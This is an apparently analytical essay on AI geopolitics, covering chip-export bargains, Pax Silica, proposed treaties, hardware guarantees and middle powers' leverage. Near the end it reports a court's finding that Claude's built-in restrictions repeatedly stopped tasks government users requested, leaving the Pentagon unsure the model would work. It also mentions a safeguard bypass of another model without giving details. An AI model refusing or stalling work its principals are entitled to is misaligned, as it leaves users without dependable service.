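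The UAE's agreements with the US show what a buyer of advanced chips may have to give in return. According to the White House, the UAE agreed in May 2025 to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as those it was building at home. It also agreed to align its national security regulations further with those of the US, with strong protections against the diversion of American technology. In November, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, provided that it met security and reporting requirements. The UAE Embassy in Washington describes the approval of chip exports as a sign of confidence after sustained talks between the two governments.

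Investment pays for the goods, and a rule against diversion limits where they can go. The promise to align regulations goes further because it has no obvious end. If Washington tightens its own rules next year, somebody has to decide whether the UAE must do the same.

G42's chief executive said in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both China and the United States. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, so this was hardly a private business decision. In February 2026, the company announced an assurance framework to meet the compliance demands of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries, as Middle East AI News reports in *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). G42's behavior looks much like that of the Caribbean governments in Sanders' lecture, which guess what a powerful partner wants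 and act before it asks.

Export policy is the right that Washington has pursued most directly. The US pressed the Dutch government hard not to license ASML's most advanced machines for sale to China, and the Dutch have never done so. In October 2023, the US also claimed control over some of ASML's older machines because they contained American parts. A year later, the Netherlands brought those machines under its own licensing, so Dutch officials now decide whether to allow their export, within limits that Washington largely proposed. The Dutch could be accepting American authority, but their government gave security reasons of its own and may have been protecting its right to decide.

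The US sometimes claims more authority than others have granted it. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. It soon reworded the announcement as a warning about risks. The first version was a command to people who might have bought nothing from the US, and it would give the US authority over them only if they accepted it.

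The US asked China, its main rival, for money rather than the alignment it sought from its partners. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, a generation behind its best, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, runs it. The first seven signatories were the US, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

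Later counts of Pax Silica's members differ, mainly because they count different things. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) gives 24 countries in June. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, gives 25 signatories of the original declaration by August, which would match Bean's count if it includes the EU but not Taiwan. The figure of 35 refers to signatories of a different document, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) that 35 countries and regions signed it in June.

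*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the original text published by Australia's Department of Industry, obliges its signatories to do very little. It describes what they "encourage", "seek" and "intend". The closest it comes to promising a benefit is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. In return, they "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each government keeps its own policy.

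The commitments in June's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, are just as loose. Its signatories support what they call pro-innovation regulation and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". Neither document includes a request to limit frontier training or admit inspectors, and if anything, the June statement commits governments to regulate AI lightly.

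Helberg has been more open about what he would like partners to give up. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) quotes him as offering "innovation sovereignty" in place of the "digital sovereignty" emphasized in the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, which he says would lead countries to duplicate investment. Duplication does raise costs, but it also gives a country an outside option, and a partner that forgoes it will have less to bargain with. The European Commission signed for the EU anyway, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) stresses new opportunities for European business.

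The June summit also produced a plan for Pax Pass, a platform for partners that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. In August the State Department invited applications for what looks like the same project under the name Silicon Highway. The system would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to assess their risk, and speed qualifying cargo through customs. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that customs decisions would remain subject to national law. Still, whoever sets the criteria for a trusted shipper would have some influence over other countries' trade, and the department has left much of the design to applicants.

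The money is modest so far. In March 2026, the State Department announced plans to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times couldn't establish how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Bureaucracy Times describes the Panama project as worth up to $50 million, although the public listing put the program's estimated total funding at $0. One of the department's funding notices, *NOFO FY26 Pax Silica AI Assistance Project 2*, lists 21 priority countries and economies. Divided equally among them, the full $250 million would come to about $12 million each, which wouldn't persuade many governments to surrender a right they cared about.

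On November 15, 2026, the original seven governments plus India, Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes its contents, based on the State Department's release. The signatories adopted a common framework for identifying critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and data systems, and sensitive technology whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage.

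They also called for stronger enforcement of national policies to protect these assets, and proposed five working groups, on subjects that include regulation, supply chains and security. According to the declaration, "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". This sounds more like an alliance than anything in the first text. A shared list matters too, because a government that has agreed that a technology is sensitive will find it harder to explain selling it to China. But no one can order a signatory to block a sale, and neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed, although ASML and TSMC are the two companies whose sales matter most. (Helberg had convened the meeting as a retreat for founders, which may be why.)

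*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, accused the ten countries of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. Bean reports the opposite complaint, that Pax Silica is non-binding and unfocused, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. The wording of the texts supports the critics Bean cites more than it supports the newspaper.

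The Philippines may be giving up more than any of the documents require. The US and the Philippines have proposed an industrial hub on the island of Luzon, about the size of 3,000 football fields. Some Filipinos fear that it would weaken their government's jurisdiction over the site. Helberg addressed this concern in an interview with Seth (2026), in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reports that tens of thousands protested against the plan. A hub, like a naval base, can't move once it is built, so both sides have reason to settle who governs the site before construction begins. The Philippines voted out the American bases in 1991, so it is unlikely to treat this as a technical question.

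### A warning about encryption

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had first told the US government, which then briefed Britain, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), from the news site The Record. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but it saw no immediate threat. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

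This is political order in Lake's sense, since secure property and private communication depend on encryption. Any government can read the announcement and move its systems to the newer standards without giving anything up in return, much as the neighbors of a protected country become safer. But Washington can choose who gets the details. A government without them knows that something is wrong but can't easily tell which of its systems to replace first.

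Britain doesn't seem to have given up any right in return for the briefing. It has shared intelligence with the US since the Second World War, so the briefing looks like one more exchange between old partners. Britain's own agency also assessed the discovery, so Britain didn't simply do as Washington said.

The case also differs from military protection, which a dominant state provides with its own forces, because two companies made the discovery and decided whom to tell. The US government could pass on the warning only because the companies had told it first.

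### From Atoms for Peace to Chips for Peace

Countries have previously traded access to a dangerous technology for limits on its use. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on December 8, 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments contribute uranium to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it became more an inspector and adviser than a supplier of fuel. The US provided reactors and fuel mostly through agreements with individual countries, where it could set its own conditions.

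The United States' 2009 nuclear agreement with the UAE is a good model of what an AI bargain might contain. In return for American nuclear technology, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, although the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids neither. It gave up a right it wasn't using and didn't need, since it could buy fuel abroad. A country that promised not to train frontier models in return for access to American ones would be making much the same trade.

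India shows how such a trade can fail. Canada gave it a research reactor and the US supplied heavy water for the reactor, on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. In 1974, India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test and called the explosion peaceful. By then India already had the reactor, and the three countries had not settled whether a bomb could count as peaceful.

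O'Keefe takes the nuclear precedent as a loose inspiration for a package of three commitments:

- Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping terrorists make a pathogen.
- The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
- Members would jointly keep dangerous AI out of the hands of non-members, through controls on chips, cloud computing and stolen models.

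The benefits are meant to compensate states for accepting the restrictions. They could include subsidized access to models, computing capacity set aside for a country's use, or cash, and O'Keefe wants the recipients to take the lead in saying what they need. He also warns of the danger that the Indian case illustrates, that a member might leave the agreement and keep the chips or models it had received. Providing access to a model that runs in an American data center carries less of this risk than shipping chips, but it leaves the recipient more dependent on the supplier.

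He doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Instead, members would negotiate standards, a central organization would publish them, and each government would put them into its own law. The organization's experts would inspect members. Members would also assess one another and could expel a state that broke the rules, which would cut it off from frontier chips and software.

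Most of the authority in this plan is formal-legal, because it comes from an agreement that members negotiated. There is little of it, since each government writes and enforces its own law. But O'Keefe also expects influential members such as the US to detect and correct lapses through intelligence, diplomacy and law enforcement, including beyond their borders, though no treaty would have given them that job. If the other members came to accept this role as rightful, the US would hold relational authority inside an organization of formal equals. O'Keefe suggests procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states".

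### Who may buy chips?

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, relies more on controlling the chips. He would start with national rules for training runs above a certain size, usually set at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations when he was writing. Only a few companies could afford such a run, and only once or twice a year. An International AI Agency would set safeguards, monitor whether governments enforced them, and promote access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulatory systems.

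An importing state would gain chips but give up the right to train frontier models without supervision. Exporters would lose sales to countries that the agency had not certified. This plan would transfer more authority than O'Keefe's, because the agency would decide whether a country could build large data centers at all. In time, auditors would trace individual chips and randomly check their locations.

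The plan depends on the supply of chips staying concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in making them involve only one to three companies, while the controlled goods used in nuclear programs have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers found ways to build frontier models with far less computing power. A country would then lose little by refusing the agreement, and the agency would have little to offer in exchange for supervision.

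His most ambitious proposal is a joint project among the US, its allies and private companies, which would move frontier training into a few highly secure facilities. It would eventually absorb the companies' separate projects. He argues that it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or single states. Allies would gain a role in a technology they couldn't afford to develop alone. In return, they would presumably contribute money and skilled people, and stop training frontier models separately.

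The US would lead the project, which could give it a great deal of authority in practice. Members can fix their shares of the cost in a founding agreement, but they can't settle in advance what to do if a half-trained model turns out to be good at designing weapons. Someone would have to decide quickly whether to stop training. NATO gave comparable military decisions to an American general, while its members kept the right to take their forces back. An ally could withdraw its money and scientists from an AI project, but it would be left without a frontier program.

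### Sharing the gains

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compare several ways of spreading AI's benefits but don't propose a single agreement. Leading states or companies could share what goes into AI (computing power, data, skilled people), access to finished systems, or the proceeds. The proceeds might reach other countries as cash, as equity in AI companies or through a global development fund.

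How much authority this involves depends on why the leading state is sharing. If it wants to reduce poverty, it can give the money away, and the recipient owes it nothing. If it wants partners to enforce its export controls or follow safety rules, it will tie the benefits to compliance. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use such conditions to push weaker states into policies against their own interests. They add that people who care about self-determination may see this as a drawback, while those with geopolitical aims may see it as an advantage.

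They also say benefit sharing might be redundant, because AI may spread quickly through ordinary markets. When they wrote, most countries already had access to ChatGPT and its main competitors. A government whose citizens can subscribe for a few dollars a month has no reason to give up a right for the same access, so a leading state could get concessions only for what the market doesn't supply, such as the newest chips, large blocks of computing power or advance warning. They suggest that a forum such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could work out the terms, with poorer countries taking part.

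### From purchase to authority

The arrangements can be ranked by how far the weaker party lets someone else decide its future conduct.

| Arrangement | What the weaker party gives | Who decides new questions | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 sales to China | Money | Each government for itself | Purchase |
| The encryption briefing | No new right, as far as anyone has said | Each government for itself | Swap between partners |
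| Pax Silica | Declared intentions and a common framework | Each government for itself | Voluntary cooperation |
| Benefit sharing (Dennis and colleagues) | Nothing, or compliance with conditions | The giver, or a forum | From gift to limited authority |
| American chip sales to the UAE | Money, security controls and regulatory alignment | Washington for exports, the UAE formally for its own law | Purchase with some deference |
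| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Domestic safety rules and access for inspectors | Members jointly, with an informal role for the US | Limited authority, mostly formal-legal |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Unsupervised frontier training | An international agency | Substantial formal-legal authority |
| Allied project (Belfield) | Separate frontier training | A US-led partnership | The most relational authority |

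The existing arrangements are all in the upper part of the table, and only the UAE's comes near authority over a country's policy. Its place is also the least certain, because the UAE has so far wanted most of what Washington required, and we can't infer from its compliance whether it would obey a demand it disliked. A better test would be whether the UAE refused a valuable offer from a Chinese company because Washington told it to, when American rules didn't clearly cover the offer.

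## Would a state that leads in AI keep such a bargain?

If the UAE turned down a valuable Chinese offer because Washington told it to, it would be relying on the United States to keep supplying chips and models. Whether that is wise depends on what the US would lose by breaking its word. For any dominant state, restraint is at least as good as abuse if

δ ≥ (b − r)/(b − n).

As before, r is the leading state's payoff from restraint, b its one-time gain from abuse, n its payoff once its partners withdraw, and δ its patience. In the starting case, with the invented values r = 4, b = 10 and n = 1, the threshold for δ was 0.67.

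### When the leader needs its partners less

Advanced AI could raise n. A country whose factories, laboratories and armed forces run largely on AI needs fewer imports, foreign workers and allied soldiers, so it would manage better alone. If n rises from 1 to 3.5 and nothing else changes, the threshold becomes 6/6.5, or about 0.92. A government that gives next year a weight of 0.9 would have kept the bargain before but would break it now, even though its partners have not changed their behavior. If n rises above 4, the government does better by breaking the bargain, however patient it is.

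AI won't replace everything that partners supply. An American radar in Greenland is useful because of its location, which AI can't change. AI could also raise r, because a leader with more to sell gains more from having customers. The numbers therefore show how sensitive the bargain is to n, but don't predict n.

Expectations could damage the exchange before n changes. If everyone knew the year in which the leader would become better off alone, the leader would have no reason for restraint in that year, so its partners would withdraw beforehand. The leader would then have no reason for restraint the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the present. An uncertain date does less harm because it only reduces δ. A leader with a patience of 0.9 and a 20% chance each year of becoming self-sufficient still has an effective δ of 0.72, which is enough in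 the starting case. Partners would have to guess how the leader sees its own prospects, and AI developers keep much of the relevant evidence secret.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a scenario in which the great powers would comply with a treaty mainly because violating it would hurt their reputation. But reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and Finke is uncertain whether they would.

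### What partners still control

The weaker parties to an AI bargain have things the US needs. In June 2026, when Washington cut off foreign access to two American models, Judith Dada listed in the *Economist* what a coalition of middle powers (in this debate, advanced economies other than the US and China) could bargain with. Her list, as guywj summarizes it in *The Future's Not Set*, runs from Dutch lithography and South Korean memory chips to Canadian energy and British talent. guywj considers each item fragile by itself but thinks they are potentially powerful in combination.

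How long each would last depends on how quickly the US could find a substitute. The table gives rough judgments, and it adds foreign markets and Taiwan's chip factories to Dada's list.

| What partners control | How soon withholding it would hurt | What would end the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines (Netherlands) | Months for parts and repairs, years for new machines | A competing machine, probably many years away |
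| Advanced chip factories (Taiwan) | Months | Enough capacity in the US, where TSMC already makes advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory (South Korea) | Months | More output from Micron, an American maker |
| Energy (Canada, Norway) | Slowly, by limiting new data centers | New American power plants |
| Markets (Europe, Japan and others) | At once, through lost sales | American AI companies earning enough at home |
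| Talent (Britain and others) | Years | AI that does most AI research itself |

Lithography looks like the most durable source of leverage. ASML shipped its first prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines in 2006, but chipmakers began using EUV in volume only around 2019. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. That includes the Netherlands. ASML makes part of its light source in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate against a Dutch embargo.

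Talent is harder to use as leverage, because foreign employees chose to work in the US and their home governments can't easily call them back. But the June order gives some idea of how much the industry relies on them, since it would have barred foreign employees of an American AI company from using the company's own models.

If partners acting together could push n down from 3.5 to −2 by withholding chips, memory and lithography, the threshold would fall from 0.92 to 0.5. However, the leader's existing chips would keep running, so the shortage might take two years to hurt. If the leader gets 3.5 for two periods after the abuse and −2 from then on, the threshold is about 0.67, the same as in the starting case. The delay weakens the threat considerably, but the threshold is still well below the 0.92 that applies without any threat.

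Partners could also supply China instead of the US. Washington would then lose their chips or machines and its main rival would gain them, which would lower n further. The threat is risky for a country that fears China or sells far more to the US than to China.

Partners that use this leverage may also lose it sooner. Tom Reed, introducing a June 2026 interview with the policy analyst Anton Leicht, notes that the US has an incentive to re-industrialize and cut its partners out. An embargo, or even a serious threat of one, would give the US another reason to do so.

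### Access that one side can switch off

On June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, in the US or abroad. Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people at the time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by turning both models off for all customers.

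The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the US government restored Mythos first to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then relaxed the controls generally at the end of June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the episode a wake-up call and described access to frontier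 models as critical infrastructure.

This is weak evidence that Washington would use access to coerce its allies. The order wasn't aimed at them, it also affected Americans, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. But the episode shows how quickly a government can cut off access, and that domestic users may get it back first.

A garrison is different because moving it takes months and requires ships, housing and somewhere else to put the troops. The Pentagon's review of American forces in Europe was still unfinished five months after it began. Soldiers also tie the protector to the host, as they did in South Korea, because an attack on the host would endanger them, whereas a model running on a server in Virginia puts no Americans at risk.

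A government can also restore access to a model within a day. That makes a short suspension a plausible threat in a minor dispute, such as one over a digital tax, where threatening to withdraw an army would be absurd. Cutting access reduces sales and customers' trust, but much of this harm falls on the company rather than the government that ordered it.

The dependent country is in a weaker bargaining position if it has given up its own models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gets benefits worth 8 a year from American models and would get 5 from its own. It will refuse any demand that would reduce its benefits by more than 3 a year. If it closes its program, rebuilding would take three years, during which it would get only 1 a year before returning to 5. Over ten years (ignoring any preference for the present), leaving would give it 3 × 1 + 7 × 5 = 38. Staying would give it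 80 minus ten times the annual demand, so it would now accept demands of up to 4.2 a year.

The rebuilt program might also be worth less than 5 a year. If the frontier had advanced so far that the program was worth only 2 a year, leaving would yield 17 over the ten years, and the country would accept demands of up to 6.3. The chips, the specialists and the knowledge of how to train a large model are all hard to replace quickly.

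Countries can keep a fallback by downloading open-weight models, which are trained models that developers publish for anyone to run. Nobody can switch off a copy that runs on a country's own machines. China's DeepSeek publishes its models this way, and Finke puts China's best models about seven months behind America's. Such models give a country a useful minimum if it loses or leaves the bargain, but this depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish them and on the country having enough chips to run them.

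### Guarantees built into chips

Engineers may be able to make access to the best models equally hard to take back. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data going in or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt the data, block computations that break an agreed rule, and sign statements about what the chip has done. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and its makers could also design it to destroy the chip.

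A leading state could use such devices to share a model without handing it over. The developers would encrypt the model so that only particular devices in the partner's own data center could decrypt and run it. The partner could use the model privately but couldn't copy it, change it or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues describe the result as "irrevocable private black box access". If foreign governments had held Fable on these terms in June, Washington could have withheld new versions but couldn't have cut off the one they already had.

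Whether access is irrevocable depends on who controls the updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install new firmware every three months or so, or stop working. This keeps the devices secure, but it also lets whoever approves the firmware end access by withholding approval. Aarne and Petrie offer two partial answers. A device could permanently allow certain approved uses, such as running a model that has passed safety checks. Or it could accept an operating license from any one of several major states, so that disabling it would require all of them to agree. The second option would protect a middle power only if at least one of those states was willing to keep licensing its devices.

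An irrevocable copy would also become outdated, because developers replace their best models within months and the guarantee doesn't oblige anyone to supply the next one. A state would also want to be sure that the other side hadn't hidden a weakness in the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each design part of it. As of 2025 the scheme was a proposal, and its proponents expected early versions to compromise on security.

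Access to a model doesn't protect a country from what the leader builds with its own models. To address this, Aarne and Petrie discuss sovereignty guarantees, which are assurances that a state's AI development won't threaten the sovereignty of others, even if that state becomes much more powerful than they are. The leader might promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents, such as very advanced missile defense. Or it might promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear offensive weapons, a promise that would also cover states without nuclear weapons. The sealed chips could help verify such promises, for instance by showing that a military drone's software was trained to refuse offensive missions. Aarne and Petrie call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report.

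They also warn that a sovereignty guarantee may come too late to protect a lagging state. It can list only the dangerous technologies that the states foresee when they sign it. By the time the leader is close to developing something unforeseen, the lagging state may be too far behind in technology and wealth to negotiate a new guarantee. The guarantee's value depends on the lagging state's ability to punish a breach, which shrinks even while the leader complies.

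Lagging states may therefore prefer to use their leverage early and ask for a balance-of-power guarantee, which would stop the leader from getting far ahead. This could mean caps on computing power, shared access to the best models, or a mutual veto over large new training runs. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, since it would let them keep most of their advantage.

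They do think a comprehensive agreement between two major blocs could be stable. In their model, winning the AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the existing balance of power, and the side that defects first has at most a 75% chance of winning. If staying in the agreement counts as 1, and defeat and catastrophe both count as 0, a defector can expect at most 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before allowing for the risk of catastrophe. Defection becomes the worse choice once that risk exceeds about 11%, close to the 10% they give.

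The argument is weaker when the partner is far behind. If the leader had a 95% chance of winning, its expected payoff from defecting would be 1.425, and the risk of catastrophe would have to reach about 30% to deter it. The risk might also be lower, because it comes largely from two rivals racing, and a middle power may be unable to race.

### Leaving an agreement to limit AI

Finke considers a hypothetical agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power used to train a frontier AI model, and asks how such an agreement should end. Most proposals have concentrated on the limits themselves. Finke reviewed a range of arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. They mainly deal with what happens if one member wants to leave.

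Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center so far. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up and began building, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it.

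An equal right to leave would be worth far more to the leading members than to the others. The US could resume frontier training soon after its notice expired, because it would still have the chips, the companies and the specialists. A middle power that had closed its program couldn't do much with four months. A longer notice period would help the weaker members, but Finke also argues that a state left with too little sovereignty becomes more likely to violate the agreement, particularly if nothing physically prevents it.

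The sealed chips might provide some physical protection by enforcing rules that no single state could change. A state that made its own chips could still leave by producing ordinary ones, but this would take time and others would probably notice. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, since each side could respond to a violation immediately by breaking the limits too. That works for China and the US, but a country with no frontier program has no such way to retaliate, so it would gain more from rules that slow the leader's exit.

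In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement led by the US and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. They propose this because they think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, but the agreement would also keep n from rising much further while it lasted.

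The US and China would initially be the only members of the council that governs it. Other countries could get security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and might face sanctions if they refused. A middle power would then depend on two dominant states instead of one. That is an improvement if each of them objects when the other breaks the rules, but not if they settle their differences at the middle power's expense.

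### Bargaining together or joining the supply chain

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks middle powers have misjudged what they can achieve, according to a summary of his argument in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). He argues that the European Union's AI Act has been delayed repeatedly and is politically risky to enforce against frontier developers, and that international rules can't bind a US government that considers control of its own AI development a strategic necessity. He thinks the wish for sovereignty leaves these countries on a "permanent periphery", and he would rather they concentrated on governing how people use AI models.

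The laws that Schwab and colleagues collected give Leicht some support. Across the 20 jurisdictions, only 22% of the relevant provisions are legally binding. None outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost all the public bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on what they find. Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful than Leicht, though, and argue that governments could close many of these gaps without waiting for an international agreement.

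Leicht is just as worried about dependence as the people he criticizes. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the written summary of his interview with Reed, reports that he expects the current lag of about four months to grow. Eventually, he says, European countries may be unable to resist American demands for land, resources or military bases, even if AI has made their citizens richer. He favors integrating into the American-led supply chain, with the US building the frontier models and its partners contributing components, advanced manufacturing and data centers. In *compute-for-access* deals, a country would build data centers quickly and trade their capacity for access to models.

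In terms of the formula, Leicht wants to raise r. If integration increased r from 4 to 6 while n stayed at 3.5, the threshold would fall from 0.92 to 0.62. Data centers abroad would also give the US something to lose, a little like an overseas naval base. The American company could delete its models remotely, but the host would keep the buildings, the power supply and probably the chips.

Integration also makes the partner more vulnerable to a cut-off. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. They may be right that most of the economic gain lies there, but a country whose hospitals and tax offices run on American models is hurt much more by losing access than one that has barely adopted them.

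Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, meant to let a country develop and use AI in line with its own interests. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* recommends a narrower version, in which middle powers pool their efforts in industrial and physical AI, especially for regulated sectors such as health care and transport, where control matters more than cost. They would make binding commitments to buy from one another, so that their companies had a large enough market to survive. This approach raises the partners' outside option instead of the leader's r. The two strategies compete for money but are otherwise compatible, and a country could buy the best American models while keeping a weaker domestic one working.

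Neither strategy gives middle powers much influence unless they act together, but they don't have to be certain that they will. In the earlier example of a slow embargo, the threshold was about 0.67 if the coalition was sure to hold. If there is only an even chance that it will hold, the threshold rises to about 0.75, still far below 0.92.

It would be difficult to keep members in the coalition. Suppose that each gets 5 if the coalition holds and 1 if it collapses, and that Washington offers one member a separate deal worth 3. That member should refuse only if it thinks the coalition has at least a 50% chance of holding. If Washington offers 4, the chance must be at least 75%. Washington would need to buy off only the one or two members with the machines or the memory. guywj recognizes this danger, and recent experience is not encouraging, since the European Union, Japan and South Korea each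 made their own trade deals with the Trump administration.

### Who can promise access?

In the older bargains, the dominant state controlled what it supplied. American troops, for example, obey the president. But private companies make the AI models, and those companies have their own policies.

The Pentagon has had trouble with this itself. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. When the company refused to relax these terms in 2026, the Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain as a security risk. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A dispute over its use in an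 overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. A month before the appeals ruling, a judge in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

Whatever the legal merits, the Pentagon's worry applies even more to other countries. If a customer as powerful as the Pentagon can't be sure that an American company's model will do what it asks, the Danish or Japanese defense ministry has even less reason to be. An American promise of access to frontier models therefore covers only part of the risk, unless Washington is also willing to compel the companies.

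A company can't make the promise alone either. According to Bove, Anthropic had resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but the directive then left it no choice. A foreign government with an Anthropic contract would still have lost its access.

Companies may also withhold models for reasons unrelated to any government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that AI developers need to slow down enough to build the technology safely (Amodei, 2026). He disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. In the passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he explained that the filters meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Amodei also favors legislation on the pace of AI development and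 suggested that a federal center could decide when a pause in training was necessary.

A pause of this kind may be entirely justified and still leave a partner without what it was counting on. It also makes it harder for subordinates to agree on what counts as abuse, because a suspension meant to pressure them could look exactly like one meant to prevent a cyberattack. The June letter, for example, gave no details of the government's concern, so foreign governments had no way to judge it for themselves.

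Partners could ask for an agreement that requires the US to show its evidence to a body like Britain's AI Security Institute within a few days of suspending access, and to restore access if it doesn't. The institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before the model's release, so at least one partner already had some of the necessary expertise. Such an agreement would fit with Anthropic's position, since the company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wants a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

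A government can also protect itself from one company's decisions by buying from several. That would have helped in June, when OpenAI's models remained available, but it wouldn't help against a directive that covered every American developer.
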